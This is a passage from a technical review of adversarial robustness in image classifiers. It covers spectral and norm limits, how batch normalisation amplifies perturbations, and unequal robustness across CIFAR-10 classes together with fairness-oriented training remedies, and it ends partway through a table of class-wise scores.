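Liang and Huang tested norm control on four convolutional networks trained on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images. They used weight decay, singular value clipping and a new penalty called norm decay. Singular value clipping is the closest of these to a spectral cap, since it sets any singular value of a convolution above a chosen limit to that limit. Norm decay adds

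(β/N) · (‖W₁‖ + … + ‖W_N‖)

to the loss, where N is the number of layers and β sets the strength. The norm here is not the spectral norm. In one version it is the l-infinity norm, the largest sum of absolute values in any row of the matrix, which limits how much a layer can enlarge an l-infinity perturbation. The other version uses columns instead of rows.

For a convolution, these norms are thousands of times faster to compute than the spectral norm. To get the l-infinity norm, one adds up the absolute values of the weights that feed each output channel and takes the largest total. Liang and Huang treat the norms as interchangeable because each bounds the others, but the bounds involve the square root of the matrix's dimensions, which is large for a convolution. Their better evidence is that the column norms hardly changed during training when clipping held the spectral norms fixed.

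All the regularised networks had robust accuracy close to zero under AutoAttack with an l-infinity budget of 8/255 or 4/255, so Liang and Huang reduced the budget to 1/255. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy at that budget, in per cent.

| Network | No regularisation | Weight decay, 0.01 | Clipping at 0.5 | Clipping at 1.5 | l-infinity norm decay, 0.01 | l-infinity norm decay, 0.0001 |
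| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-11 | 90.4 / 60.2 | 91.6 / 56.3 | 87.6 / 48.8 | 90.0 / 54.1 | 91.8 / 56.9 | 90.8 / 60.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 93.2 / 37.0 | 94.3 / 28.2 | 93.6 / 35.2 | 94.2 / 43.2 | 93.0 / 20.0 | 93.1 / 38.9 |
| SENet-18 | 93.1 / 35.7 | 94.2 / 23.5 | 93.8 / 30.5 | 93.8 / 35.2 | 93.0 / 28.6 | 92.8 / 37.6 |
| RegNetX-200MF | 91.8 / 34.8 | 93.6 / 23.7 | 93.9 / 27.7 | 93.0 / 29.0 | 93.4 / 23.2 | 91.8 / 27.9 |

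Strong weight decay raised clean accuracy by 1 to 2 points in every network and lowered robust accuracy by 4 to 12 points. Strong l-infinity norm decay lowered robust accuracy by 3 to 17 points. Mild penalties made less difference, and some of the small changes may be noise.

Clipping lowered robust accuracy in VGG-11 and RegNetX at every setting, but raised it in ResNet-18 by 6 points at a limit of 1.5 and by 7 at a limit of 0.1. The experiments show that lowering the norms can help but is an unreliable way to gain robustness. Even the best result gives no protection at the usual budget.

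Liang and Huang suggest that a network with constrained weights may have to give up local flatness to keep its clean accuracy, because ordinary training rewards only clean accuracy. They measured layer norms and accuracies but not local Lipschitz constants, so this remains a guess.

They also trained the four networks with PGD adversarial training, TRADES and adversarial logit pairing, which pushes the network towards similar scores for clean and perturbed images. The layers' l-infinity norms were about as large as in the ordinarily trained networks, and sometimes much larger. The adversarially trained networks were still far more robust at 8/255, so robustness doesn't require small layer norms. The comparison does not show that large norms are harmless in general, partly because the networks used batch normalisation.

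### How normalisation layers undo a limit on the weights

Batch normalisation divides each feature by its spread over a batch of images, which cancels any rescaling of the weights just before it. Applying spectral normalisation to those weights therefore does not change the network's outputs, though it can change how training proceeds. For the same reason, a large norm in a convolution followed by batch normalisation is a poor indicator of how sensitive the network is.

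During testing, batch normalisation usually uses stored averages, so it multiplies each feature by a fixed number. The largest of these numbers is the layer's norm. Liang and Huang found that this norm sometimes grew enormously when they penalised the norms of the convolutions, apparently to compensate. When they limited it to 5, robust accuracy stayed about as low as before. But eight successive layers with a norm of 5 could still enlarge a perturbation by a factor of 390,625, so this experiment did not test a network with a small Lipschitz constant.

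Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, prove that the Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with depth even when every weight matrix is orthogonal. A batch of two images with two features each is enough to see why. Image A has features (1, 1) and image B has (0, 0). Every layer rotates the features by 30 degrees, using the matrix

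W = [0.87 −0.5; 0.5 0.87],

and then divides each feature by its length over the batch. The rotation takes A to (1.37, 0.37) and leaves B at (0, 0). The two features have lengths 1.37 and 0.37, and dividing by them returns A to (1, 1). The batch therefore passes through any number of layers unchanged.

If we perturb B to (0.0010, 0.0037), the rotation gives (0.0027, 0.0027), which has the same length. The division then gives (0.0020, 0.0075), so the perturbation has doubled. It doubles again in each later layer while it remains small compared with A, so a network with m such layers has a Lipschitz constant of at least 2^m, which is more than a million for 20 layers.

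The growth comes from dividing the second feature by 0.37, which multiplies it by 2.7. Using stored averages would not prevent this, because the division would be the same. A product bound that included the normalisation layers would account for this growth, since it would contain a factor of 2.7 for each layer. A bound based only on the weight matrices would incorrectly be 1.

The theorem covers batches of k images with k features each, for any k of at least 2. Every layer has the same width, an orthogonal weight matrix and a linear activation. Batch normalisation uses the current batch and doesn't subtract the mean. The input is the whole batch, so the attacker may alter any image in it. For every depth m, some weights give a Lipschitz constant of at least C · e^(γm), where C and γ are positive and do not depend on m.

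The proof compares two nearly identical batches. In one, the rows of the batch matrix are linearly dependent, as when B is all zeros, and no layer can remove this dependence. In the other, a tiny perturbation has made the rows independent. Suitable rotations followed by normalisation make the second matrix's singular values more and more equal, until the smallest is well above zero. The two outputs are then a fixed distance apart, although the inputs were exponentially close. The result extends to batch normalisation that subtracts the mean, if the batch is slightly larger. It also extends to ReLU networks, but only by adding 2 to every normalised value so that ReLU never receives a negative input.

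Such growth can produce adversarial examples. Soleymani and colleagues add a linear readout to the same network and show that an exponentially small perturbation can flip a prediction with a fixed margin. But they chose the weights for this purpose, and their theorem does not show that training would produce them. In their simulation with k = 2, the distance between the constructed batches grew exponentially with depth, while the distance between randomly chosen nearby batches hardly grew.

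Their tests on trained networks used random noise instead of attacks. They treated each image as a matrix of pixels and compared noise that changed only its singular values with noise added by pixel, row or column, all of the same overall size. A ResNet56 with batch normalisation, trained on CIFAR-10, tolerated the singular-value noise much better. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, small networks with batch normalisation lost accuracy more abruptly than matching networks without it once the noise passed a moderate level.

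This supports the theorem only loosely, because the theorem concerns the rank of a batch of images, not of a single image. Row and column noise also did more damage than singular-value noise, even though it often left measures of an image's rank unchanged or lowered them. The experiments did not vary a limit on the weights, so they do not show how spectral normalisation and batch normalisation interact in a trained network.

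Other normalisation layers can have a similar effect. Layer normalisation, which is common in transformers, divides each input's features by their spread. For example, dividing a vector of length 0.01 by its length turns a perpendicular perturbation of 0.001 into one of about 0.1. Practical versions add a small constant to the denominator, which limits the amplification, but the limit can be very high.

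### What a norm limit can still do

Liang and Huang's counterexamples show that a network can be robust without small layer norms. They do not affect the theorem that a small Lipschitz bound guarantees robustness when the bound includes every layer and the margins are large. The open question is whether training can produce a network that meets both conditions. Liang and Huang's regularised networks do not settle this, because their batch normalisation layers could amplify perturbations and their loss did not target certified margins. Certified networks meet both conditions, and their certified accuracy is direct evidence that training can produce such networks at small l2 radii.

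Liang and Huang used AutoAttack, with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, on one network with orthogonal convolutions. Its clean accuracy was 72.2% and its robust accuracy was 8.4%, when the best published robust accuracy was 59.5%. This is a poor result, but the budget allows perturbations with l2 norms up to about four times the largest radius usually certified, so a network can fail this test without violating its certified guarantee.

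A norm limit may also reduce overfitting, which would explain why Farnia and colleagues improved robust accuracy by adding one to adversarial training. Liang and Huang never combined norm control with adversarial training, so their results do not contradict this. They often saw clean accuracy rise, as we would expect if overfitting fell.

But other regularisers can also reduce overfitting. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that correctly classified 93.5% of attacked training images but only 43.5% of attacked test images. With TRADES, this gap fell from 43 points to 26 when they added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and does not limit layer norms. Robust accuracy rose from 48.6% to 52.3%, clean accuracy stayed at about 84.5%, and the local Lipschitz constant fell from 13.1 to 8.1. With standard adversarial training,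 dropout narrowed the gap by 6 points but slightly lowered robust accuracy.

To attribute a gain in robustness to the spectral norm in particular, an experiment would have to compare a cap on the norm with dropout and early stopping on the same adversarially trained network, each tuned equally well. The cap would have to include batch normalisation. Measuring margins and local Lipschitz constants on test images would then show whether the cap had made the network flatter relative to its margins or had only changed its scale. Farnia and colleagues came closest to this when they compared regularisers, but they tuned only the cap and did not measure local Lipschitz constants.

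None of these experiments gives accuracy by class. However, the distances between CIFAR-10 images rule out one explanation for a network having much lower robust accuracy on one class, namely that its images lie too close to those of another class for any classifier to protect them. The minimum distance of 0.212 covers every pair of classes, so even the closest two are more than three times as far apart as a budget of 8/255 requires.

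## Unequal robustness across classes after adversarial training

Cats are the least robust class in CIFAR-10 after adversarial training, although the dataset contains as many cats as ships or lorries. The distances between images do not make this result unavoidable, so the explanation must lie in what networks learn and how adversarial training treats each class.

### Accuracy by class

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 twice, once normally and once with PGD adversarial training. The table gives percentage accuracy by class. The attack was 20-step PGD with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, and it reduced the normally trained network's accuracy to 0% on every class.

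| Class | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Robust, adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aeroplane | 96.0 | 88.3 | 55.1 |
| Car | 98.2 | 93.9 | 65.7 |
| Bird | 93.6 | 76.7 | 31.6 |
| Cat | 88.7 | 65.2 | 17.3 |
| Deer | 93.9 | 79.2 | 25.3 |
| Dog | 90.0 | 73.1 | 33.6 |
| Frog | 94.9 | 87.4 | 48.5 |
| Horse | 94.8 | 90.2 | 53.0 |
| Ship | 96.5 | 93.6 | 59.2 |
| Lorry | 95.7 | 90.5 | 57.7 |

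After ordinary training, clean accuracy was 9.5 points lower for cats than for cars. Adversarial training widened that gap to 28.7 points and left a 48.4-point gap in robust accuracy. Cats lost the most clean accuracy and gained the least robustness. However, deer had higher clean accuracy than dogs but lower robust accuracy, so the two measures did not rank the classes identically.

Xu and colleagues found similar gaps with a wider network, with l2 attacks and on SVHN. On SVHN, robust accuracy was 61.2% for the digit 1 and 26.3% for the digit 8. Randomised smoothing, which certifies predictions by taking a vote over many noisy copies of an image, also did worst on cats and dogs.

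In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) tested four versions of adversarial training against five attacks on CIFAR-10. Cats had the lowest robust accuracy and cars the highest in all 20 combinations. Even on MNIST, where average robust accuracy was above 95%, the best and worst classes were 6 percentage points apart. Among 12 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, the gap reached 80 points.

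A weak attack can overstate accuracy on the worst class more than average accuracy. Tian and colleagues modified PGD by adding a temperature that sharpens the network's output probabilities. Against MART, a variant of adversarial training that concentrates on misclassified images, the modified attack lowered robust accuracy from 58.2% to 54.3% on average and from 35.4% to 26.3% on cats, the worst class.

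### Similar classes

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) looked for the cause of the differences in accuracy between classes by testing what changes them. They set out their questions and methods before running the main experiments. For each network, they listed how far each class's accuracy was from the average, above or below. They then compared these lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists match exactly. On CIFAR-10, the similarity between different architectures was above 0.93. Changing the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule or the weight decay made even less difference. The pattern therefore seems to come mainly from the images.

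One suggested explanation is that a class is weak when another class has very similar features. The mistakes Tian and colleagues found fit this explanation. Attacks mostly made models mistake animals for other animals and vehicles for other vehicles, often in both directions, as with cats and dogs. On STL-10, a dataset with similar classes, attacks almost never made models mistake dogs for lorries.

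Lee and colleagues, who introduced the training method DAFA in 2024, found that attacked images from the worst-performing class are mostly assigned to similar classes. They showed in theory and in experiments that robust fairness gets worse as classes get closer together.

A robust boundary between cats and dogs is harder to learn, even though CIFAR-10 images are far apart. A photograph of a cat and one of a dog can differ in thousands of pixels and still share most of the features that a network uses to recognise animals.

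Classes with similar clean accuracy can still differ in robustness. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) gives an example in which three classes have similar accuracy, but one lies much closer to a decision boundary, so an attacker could fool the network on that class with smaller perturbations.

### How robust training can move a boundary

Similarity helps explain which classes are weak, but not why adversarial training widens the gap. Xu and colleagues show one way this can happen, using two equally common classes whose features follow Gaussian distributions. The more spread-out class is harder to classify. In their two-feature example, the compact class is centred at (−2, −2) with a variance of 1 in each feature, and the spread-out class is centred at (2, 2) with a variance of 2. The attacker can change each feature by up to 0.5.

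1. The two features are equally informative, so the best linear classifier adds them and compares the sum with a threshold. The sum has mean −4 and standard deviation 1.41 for the compact class, and mean 4 and standard deviation 2 for the spread-out class.
2. Ordinary training chooses the threshold with the lowest average error, which is −0.56. It lies on the compact class's side of zero because the other class needs more room. The error is 1.1% for the spread-out class and 0.8% for the compact class.
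3. The strongest attack moves both features by 0.5 towards the other class. This shifts each sum by 1, so the means become −3 and 3 while the spreads stay the same.
4. Robust training chooses the best threshold for these attacked points, which is −0.35. The extra room for the spread-out class shrinks as the centres move closer together, so the boundary moves towards that class.
5. On clean points, the error of the spread-out class rises to 1.5%, while that of the compact class falls to 0.5%.

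The average clean error rises only from 0.94% to 0.99%, so the wider gap is not just a side effect of a worse classifier. Under attack, the old threshold gives errors of 3.7% for the spread-out class and 4.3% for the compact class, while the new threshold gives 4.7% and 3.1%. Robust training therefore lowers the average error under attack by about 0.1 points but raises the error of the harder, spread-out class by one point.

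In real networks, unlike in the model, adversarial training raises every class's robust accuracy from near zero and usually lowers every class's clean accuracy. Xu and colleagues account for the drop in clean accuracy by adding to the model many weak features that an attacker can reverse. A robust classifier has to ignore these features, which raises the clean error of both classes, especially the harder one. A class in the model is still hard because its examples are spread out, whereas cats seem to be hard because they resemble several other classes.

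### Larger training budgets

In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, Ma, Wang and Liu (2022) trained a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 with l-infinity budgets from 4/255 to 16/255 and tested each version with a one-step attack at 16/255. Between the smallest and largest training budgets, average robust accuracy rose from 28.9% to 41.3%. Ships gained 28 points and horses 12, but cats fell from 12.0% to 7.8% and deer from 17.5% to 13.7%. The standard deviation across classes rose from 11 to 20 points.

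They found the same trend with other networks, on CIFAR-100 and with TRADES. They also proved, for a linear classifier and two Gaussian classes, that the variance grows with the training budget under certain conditions on the classes' spreads.

But variance is a poor measure of unfairness when robust accuracy is close to zero, because the classes then have little room to differ. For a ResNet18 under 20-step PGD at 16/255, raising the training budget from 4/255 to 16/255 increased average robust accuracy from 3.5% to 22.5% and the standard deviation from about 3 to 11 points. The standard deviation divided by the average fell from 0.89 to 0.50. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) uses this ratio to measure robust fairness, by which the larger budget made the network fairer. The losses for cats and deer are clearer evidence of a tradeoff,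 although they were measured under a one-step attack.

*CFA* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured robustness with 10-step PGD at 8/255 and found that the effect of the training budget depends on when training stops. Around epochs 101 to 120, when average robust accuracy was highest, larger budgets kept helping the easy classes, but birds, cats and deer became less robust once the budget exceeded 8/255. By epochs 181 to 200, the networks had overfitted, and larger budgets helped every class, apparently by reducing the overfitting.

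The worst class's accuracy also varied by nearly 10 points between some neighbouring epochs, while the average changed by less than 1. At epoch 108, average accuracy was 53.2% and worst-class accuracy was 23.5%. Two epochs later, the figures were 52.6% and 28.1%. Choosing a different epoch therefore raised worst-class accuracy by 4.6 points without any fairness method, so small differences between published methods may mean little.

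### Different weights and budgets for each class

Fair Robust Learning (FRL), the remedy that Xu and colleagues propose, splits robust error into two parts. Clean error covers images that the network misclassifies without an attack, and boundary error covers those that it misclassifies only under attack. FRL aims to keep each class's error of either kind from exceeding the average by more than a set amount, such as 5 percentage points. It starts with an adversarially trained network and repeats these steps:

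1. Measure both errors for each class on held-out images.
2. For any class over a limit, increase the weight of that error in the training loss in proportion to the excess.
3. Train with the new weights.

Increasing the weights did not work well for boundary errors. For deer, it lowered the boundary error but raised the clean error. Xu and colleagues therefore added a second method, which trains classes with high boundary errors on larger perturbations, up to 16/255. Together, the two methods raised worst-class robust accuracy under PGD from 17.3% to 30.5% and average robust accuracy from 43.6% to 47.3%. Worst-class clean accuracy rose from 66.2% to 73.2%, while average clean accuracy fell from 84.5% to 83.0%. Part of the gain in average robustness may come from the loss, which FRL adapts from TRADES. With a strong setting, TRADES alone reached an average robust accuracy of 50.7%, but only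 22.4% for the worst class.

CFA, the method of Wei and colleagues, instead gives hard classes smaller budgets. It sets the budget of class k to

ε_k = (λ + t_k) · ε,

where t_k is the class's robust accuracy on training images in the previous epoch and λ is a constant. If λ is 0.5 and ε is 8/255, a class at 30% trains with a budget of 6.4/255 and a class at 70% with 9.6/255. A similar rule adjusts TRADES so that hard classes put more weight on clean accuracy. CFA also averages the network's weights over many epochs, leaving out epochs in which the worst class's robust accuracy on held-out images is below a threshold. This reduced the changes in worst-class accuracy between neighbouring epochs to less than 1 point.

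FRL and CFA change a hard class's perturbation budget in opposite directions, yet both can help. Wei and colleagues explain that larger budgets reduce overfitting late in training, while smaller ones suit hard classes when average robustness peaks.

DAFA also gives each class its own loss weight and perturbation budget, but it trades robustness between similar classes. For example, shifting the boundary between cats and dogs can make the network more robust on cats, because attacks often turn cats into dogs. Making the network less robust on cars would do little for cats, since attacks rarely confuse the two.

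### Training for the worst mix of classes

Worst-class adversarial training (WAT), from 2023, tries to minimise the robust loss of whichever class has the highest. Putting all the weight on one class can make training unstable, so WAT uses the Hedge algorithm to change the weights gradually. In each round, Hedge multiplies each class's weight by e^(s · loss), where s is a step size, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. For example, if two classes start with equal weights and keep losses of 1.5 and 0.5, their weights after ten rounds with s = 0.1 are 0.73 and 0.27. Hedge is a "no-regret" method because, over many rounds, its average weighted loss comes close to the average loss of the class with the highest total loss.

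Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning (FAAL), from 2024, weights the classes to make the loss as high as possible while keeping the weights close to equal. It measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The network then trains on this weighted loss, which prepares it for the worst mix of classes within the limit.

Class Optimal Distribution Adversarial Training (CODAT), introduced by Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, uses the chi-squared divergence instead. The best weights then have a simple formula. With K classes, the weight of class k is

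(1/K) · (1 + √c · (R_k − R)/s),

where R_k is the class's robust loss, R is the average over classes, s is the standard deviation and c limits the divergence from equal weights. Substituting these weights into the loss gives

R + √c · s,

so CODAT amounts to penalising uneven losses. Suppose four classes have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3, and c is 0.5. The last class gets a weight of 0.56 and the others get 0.15 each. The weighted loss is 2.11, compared with a plain average of 1.5.

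The formula can give a class a negative weight. With c = 0.5, this happens to any class whose loss is more than 1.4 standard deviations below the average, and training would then increase that class's loss.

Ma and colleagues had earlier penalised the variance of the class losses instead of their standard deviation. For a ResNet18 trained and tested at 16/255, this lowered the standard deviation of robust accuracy under PGD from 11.3 to 10.3 points without lowering the average.

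None of these remedies limits a spectral norm, whether of the weights or of the confusion matrix.

### The cost in average accuracy

Zhi and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, using AutoAttack at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The comparison includes two other remedies, BAT and CFOL. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) introduced BAT, which tries to even out how easily attacks succeed against each class and how often they lead to each wrong class. CFOL is another worst-class method that uses Hedge. The figures are percentage accuracies.

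| Method | Average clean | Worst-class clean | Average robust | Worst-class robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | 83.8 | 65.4 | 47.0 | 18.8 |
| TRADES | 82.4 | 68.3 | 49.5 | 24.5 |
| FRL | 83.5 | 71.1 | 46.1 | 26.4 |
| BAT | 86.5 | 75.2 | 44.9 | 21.9 |
| CFOL | 81.4 | 64.7 | 43.0 | 22.1 |
| WAT | 80.1 | 65.2 | 46.8 | 30.9 |
| CODAT | 80.6 | 66.4 | 46.6 | 32.3 |

Compared with standard adversarial training, CODAT raised robust accuracy by 13.5 points on the worst class and lowered average robust accuracy by only 0.4 points. With each network's worst class excluded, the average was 48.2% for CODAT and 50.1% for standard adversarial training. CODAT also lowered average clean accuracy by 3.2 points. Compared with TRADES, its robust accuracy was 7.8 points higher on the worst class but 3 points lower on average.

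Improving the worst class under attack did not always improve the worst class on clean images. WAT and CODAT had the highest worst-class robust accuracy, but their worst-class clean accuracy was within about a point of standard adversarial training. BAT had the highest clean accuracy on both measures and the smallest gain in worst-class robust accuracy of the five remedies.

Gains on one dataset may not carry over to another. On SVHN, BAT's worst-class robust accuracy was 15.8%, about half the 31.9% achieved by standard adversarial training, and its average was also about half. FRL raised worst-class robust accuracy on SVHN by about one percentage point.

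On CIFAR-100, all the methods had worst-class robust accuracies of 1% or 2%, a difference of one image because each class has only 100 test images. Zhi and colleagues also report a "fairness elasticity coefficient", which rises with relative gains for the worst class and falls with relative losses in the average. It can be misleading when the baseline is so low. CFOL scored 2.55, far above the baseline value of 1, because its worst class went from one correct image to two, although average robust accuracy fell from 22.2% to 20.7%. The 2025 work on soft label distillation avoids this problem by averaging over the worst 10% of classes on CIFAR-100.

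### Changing the labels

Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, change the training labels instead of the class weights. Their network has extra outputs for the transformations used to augment the training images. Each label puts 97% of its weight on the true class and 3% on the transformation. They fine-tuned a ResNet50 on ImageNet for ten epochs, using 10-step PGD with an l-infinity budget of 0.03 (about 8/255). They tested it with 40-step PGD at the same budget. The table gives average accuracy in per cent and, in brackets, the standard deviation across classes in percentage points.

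| Training | Clean | Under PGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 79.1 (15.7) | 5.9 (4.7) |
| Adversarial | 67.8 (17.8) | 29.7 (15.8) |
| Adversarial, with extra labels | 73.3 (16.8) | 67.3 (15.3) |

Amerehi and Healy report that the extra labels reduced class imbalance by 5.73%. This figure is the relative fall in the standard deviation of clean errors, and the absolute fall was only about 1 point. Under attack, the standard deviation fell by less than half a point. Most of the improvement was in average accuracy, and they do not report results for the worst class.

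The average accuracy under attack also needs a stronger test. It was only 6 points below clean accuracy, compared with a gap of 38 points after standard adversarial training. The gap may be small because the attack raised the loss by changing the extra transformation outputs, which need not change the predicted class. An attack that targets only the class outputs, or AutoAttack, could check this. A certificate would not depend on the choice of attack, and *GF-Score* (2026) proposes a certified way to evaluate robustness class by class.

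## Whether constraining layers narrows the gap between classes

The remedies in the previous section treat classes differently, by changing their weights, perturbation budgets or labels. A limit on the layers' spectral norms can't do this, because images of every class pass through the same layers. It could still even out robustness across classes as a side effect, but neither the theory nor the available experiments give much reason to expect that.

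### One Lipschitz bound for all classes

The certified radius of an image is margin / (√2 · L), and L is the same for every image, so two classes can differ in certified radius only if their margins differ. Suppose a typical lorry has a margin of 0.9 and a typical cat has a margin of 0.3. With L = 1, their radii are about 0.64 and 0.21. If we halve L and the margins stay the same, the radii double to 1.27 and 0.42. The cat is safer than before, but the lorry's radius is still three times the cat's, and the difference between them has doubled from 0.42 to 0.85.

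At best, the margins stay unchanged when L falls. They can also shrink along with L and leave the radii the same, as in the earlier rescaling example. A tighter calculation of L for the same network enlarges the certified radii but doesn't move the decision boundary, so accuracy under attack stays the same. As Brau and colleagues point out, training has to push the boundary away from the images.

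A finer certificate replaces √2 · L with the steepest slope of the difference between two class scores, which can vary from pair to pair. If the readout weights of two classes have length 1 and are at right angles, the difference between the scores can change √2 times as fast as the features. At 60 degrees, it can change only as fast as the features. But all classes share the layers before the readout, so limiting the norms of those layers scales every pair's bound by the same factor.

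Robust accuracy is a share of images rather than an average radius, so the effect of constraining layers on it also depends on the attack budget ε. Suppose the lorries' margins are spread evenly from 0 to 1.8 and the cats' from 0 to 0.6, so the averages are still 0.9 and 0.3. An image is certified if its margin is at least √2 · L · ε. The table shows certified accuracy in per cent and the gap in percentage points.

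| l2 budget | L | Lorries | Cats | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.42 | 1 | 67 | 0 | 67 |
| 0.42 | 0.5 | 83 | 50 | 33 |
| 1.06 | 1 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| 1.06 | 0.5 | 58 | 0 | 58 |

Halving L halves the gap at the smaller budget, because many cat images cross the threshold, but more than triples it at the larger budget, because only lorry images cross it. Neither class loses certified accuracy at either budget as long as the margins stay the same.

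### How the limit changes the margins

In practice, a norm limit also affects which margins training can reach. In principle, it need not reduce accuracy or certified robustness for any class. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) proves that a Lipschitz function can classify and certify every image correctly if the classes are far enough apart. Real networks fall well short of this. According to *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023), fitting the training data generally seems harder for 1-Lipschitz networks than generalising from it.

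When a network can't fit every image, the loss determines which ones it fails to fit. A network with Lipschitz bound L is L times a network with bound 1, so halving L under an unchanged loss is like doubling the loss temperature t. The earlier formula gives how strongly the loss pushes up a margin. At t = 0.1, this strength is 0.047 for the cat with a margin of 0.3 and 0.00012 for the lorry with a margin of 0.9, so the cat gets nearly 400 times as much training effort. At t = 1, the strengths are 0.43 and 0.29. A tighter bound therefore shifts effort from hard images towards easy ones, unless the temperature is also lowered.

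Constraining the norms of layers could widen the gap between classes. But it can also reduce overfitting, which might help the hard classes most. Only experiments can show which effect is larger.

### Regularisation can help one class and hurt another

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, studied how common regularisers affect individual ImageNet classes. They trained 20 ResNet50s at each of several settings and compared clean accuracy by class. Random cropping, which trains the network on randomly chosen parts of each image, raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on barn spiders from 68% to 46%. Small crops leave only some kinds of object recognisable.

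That explanation does not apply to weight decay, which ignores the content of the images, yet weight decay also helped some classes and hurt others. For 30% of the ResNet50's classes, a statistical test at 95% confidence rejected the hypothesis that weight decay had raised accuracy. The figure was 17% for a DenseNet121 and 79% for a small ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network. The ConvNeXt figure is so high that it probably reflects a poor setting for the whole network.

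Developers usually choose the strength of a regulariser by its average validation accuracy, although the best strength varies between classes. The ResNet50 reached an average accuracy of 77.3% with the best single crop setting for all classes, and would have reached 79.4% with the best setting for each class. Farnia and colleagues also chose their cap on the layers' norms by average validation accuracy, so their choice could have favoured some classes.

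Using a regulariser only for the classes that benefit doesn't solve the problem. When Balestriero and colleagues applied random cropping only to those classes, accuracy on the others fell about as much as before. Applying weight decay only when the network trains on images of certain classes would, on average, mean weaker weight decay for the whole network. The same is true of a spectral norm penalty, since it also acts on weights that all classes share.

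These experiments measured clean accuracy and did not control spectral norms. They show that a constraint applied equally to all classes can still affect them unequally, but they do not show which classes would benefit most from a spectral cap under attack.

### Unequal feature spectra

Classes also differ in how widely their features spread. In *Balanced Data, Imbalanced Spectra*, Kaushik, Liu and colleagues (2024) measure this spread with the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of each class's features, which give the variance in different directions. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the most accurate classes had smaller eigenvalues throughout than the least accurate. Across 11 pretrained networks, differences between classes in these eigenvalues correlated strongly with differences in clean accuracy, even though the classes were balanced.

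For two Gaussian classes and a linear classifier, the error of a class is

Q(distance of the class mean from the boundary / spread of the class across the boundary),

where Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. If both means are 2 units from the boundary and the spreads are 1 and 2, the errors are 2.3% and 15.9%. Halving every feature halves the distances and the spreads, so the errors stay the same. To narrow the gap, a norm limit would have to reduce the second class's spread by a larger factor than its distance from the boundary. Clipping a layer's largest singular values might do this if they mostly amplify variation within that class, but it could also remove a direction that separates the two classes.

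The worst class can have a lower error when the gap is wider. In one of their simulations, Kaushik and colleagues gave one class equal numbers of large and small eigenvalues and varied the mix for the other. The gap was smallest when both classes had the same mix, but both had their lowest errors when the second class had only small eigenvalues.

### A separate margin for each class

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, use differences in features to set a training margin for each class. They divide the scores of an image of class y by γ_y before computing cross-entropy, where

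γ_y is proportional to (‖μ_y‖² + s_y²)^(1/3).

Here μ_y is the mean feature vector of the class, and s_y² is the average squared distance of its features from that mean. The sum ‖μ_y‖² + s_y² is the average squared length of the features. If one class has a sum eight times as large as another's, its γ is twice as large. With a larger γ, the loss keeps pushing the margin up until it reaches a higher value.

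The cube root comes from a bound on test error that contains the sum of a_k/γ_k² over the classes, where a_k is the average squared length for class k. If the average γ is fixed, this sum is smallest when γ_k is proportional to the cube root of a_k. A second term in the loss pulls images of the same class together in feature space when they are unusually far apart.

The table gives clean accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100, with the classes ranked by accuracy and divided into thirds.

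| Training | All classes | Easiest third | Hardest third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 70.9 | 84.5 | 56.7 |
| Same γ for every class | 70.6 | 84.6 | 56.5 |
| Separate γ for each class | 72.8 | 85.1 | 60.4 |
| Separate γ and second term | 73.9 | 85.9 | 61.9 |

Separate margins raised accuracy most on the hardest classes without lowering it on the easiest. In another test, which used a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, the full method raised accuracy from 62.5% to 71.6% on cats and from 91.4% to 92.1% on cars.

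Using the same γ for every class made almost no difference. A shared γ is a loss temperature, so in a norm-limited network it would act like changing L. But the ResNet-32 had no such limit and could cancel a shared γ by enlarging all its scores. This result is therefore only weak evidence about networks with a fixed Lipschitz bound.

Zhu and colleagues also compared margins, defined as the predicted probability of the true class minus the highest probability among the others. The full method raised the average margin from 0.236 to 0.435 for the easiest third and from 0.093 to 0.289 for the hardest. The ratio between the two averages fell from 2.5 to 1.5, while the difference stayed at about 0.14. Zhu and colleagues did not run attacks or measure slopes, so the larger margins do not establish that the networks became more robust.

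### Class scores for robust networks

*GF-Score*, from April 2026, attempts to measure robustness by class. It scores each correctly classified image as √(π/2) (about 1.25) times the difference between the confidence for the true class and the highest confidence for any other class, so confidences of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.75. Misclassified images score 0. It then averages the scores within each class and reports the lowest class average, the difference between the highest and lowest, and a Gini coefficient. The Gini coefficient measures inequality relative to the average and is 0 when all classes are equal.

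The paper applied the method to 22 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for adversarial robustness. Of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks, 13 had their lowest score on cats and the other four on dogs. Ten of the 17 had their highest score on cars. The table shows four of these networks under their RobustBench names.

| Network | Average score | Lowest class | Highest class | Difference | Gini coefficient |
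| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
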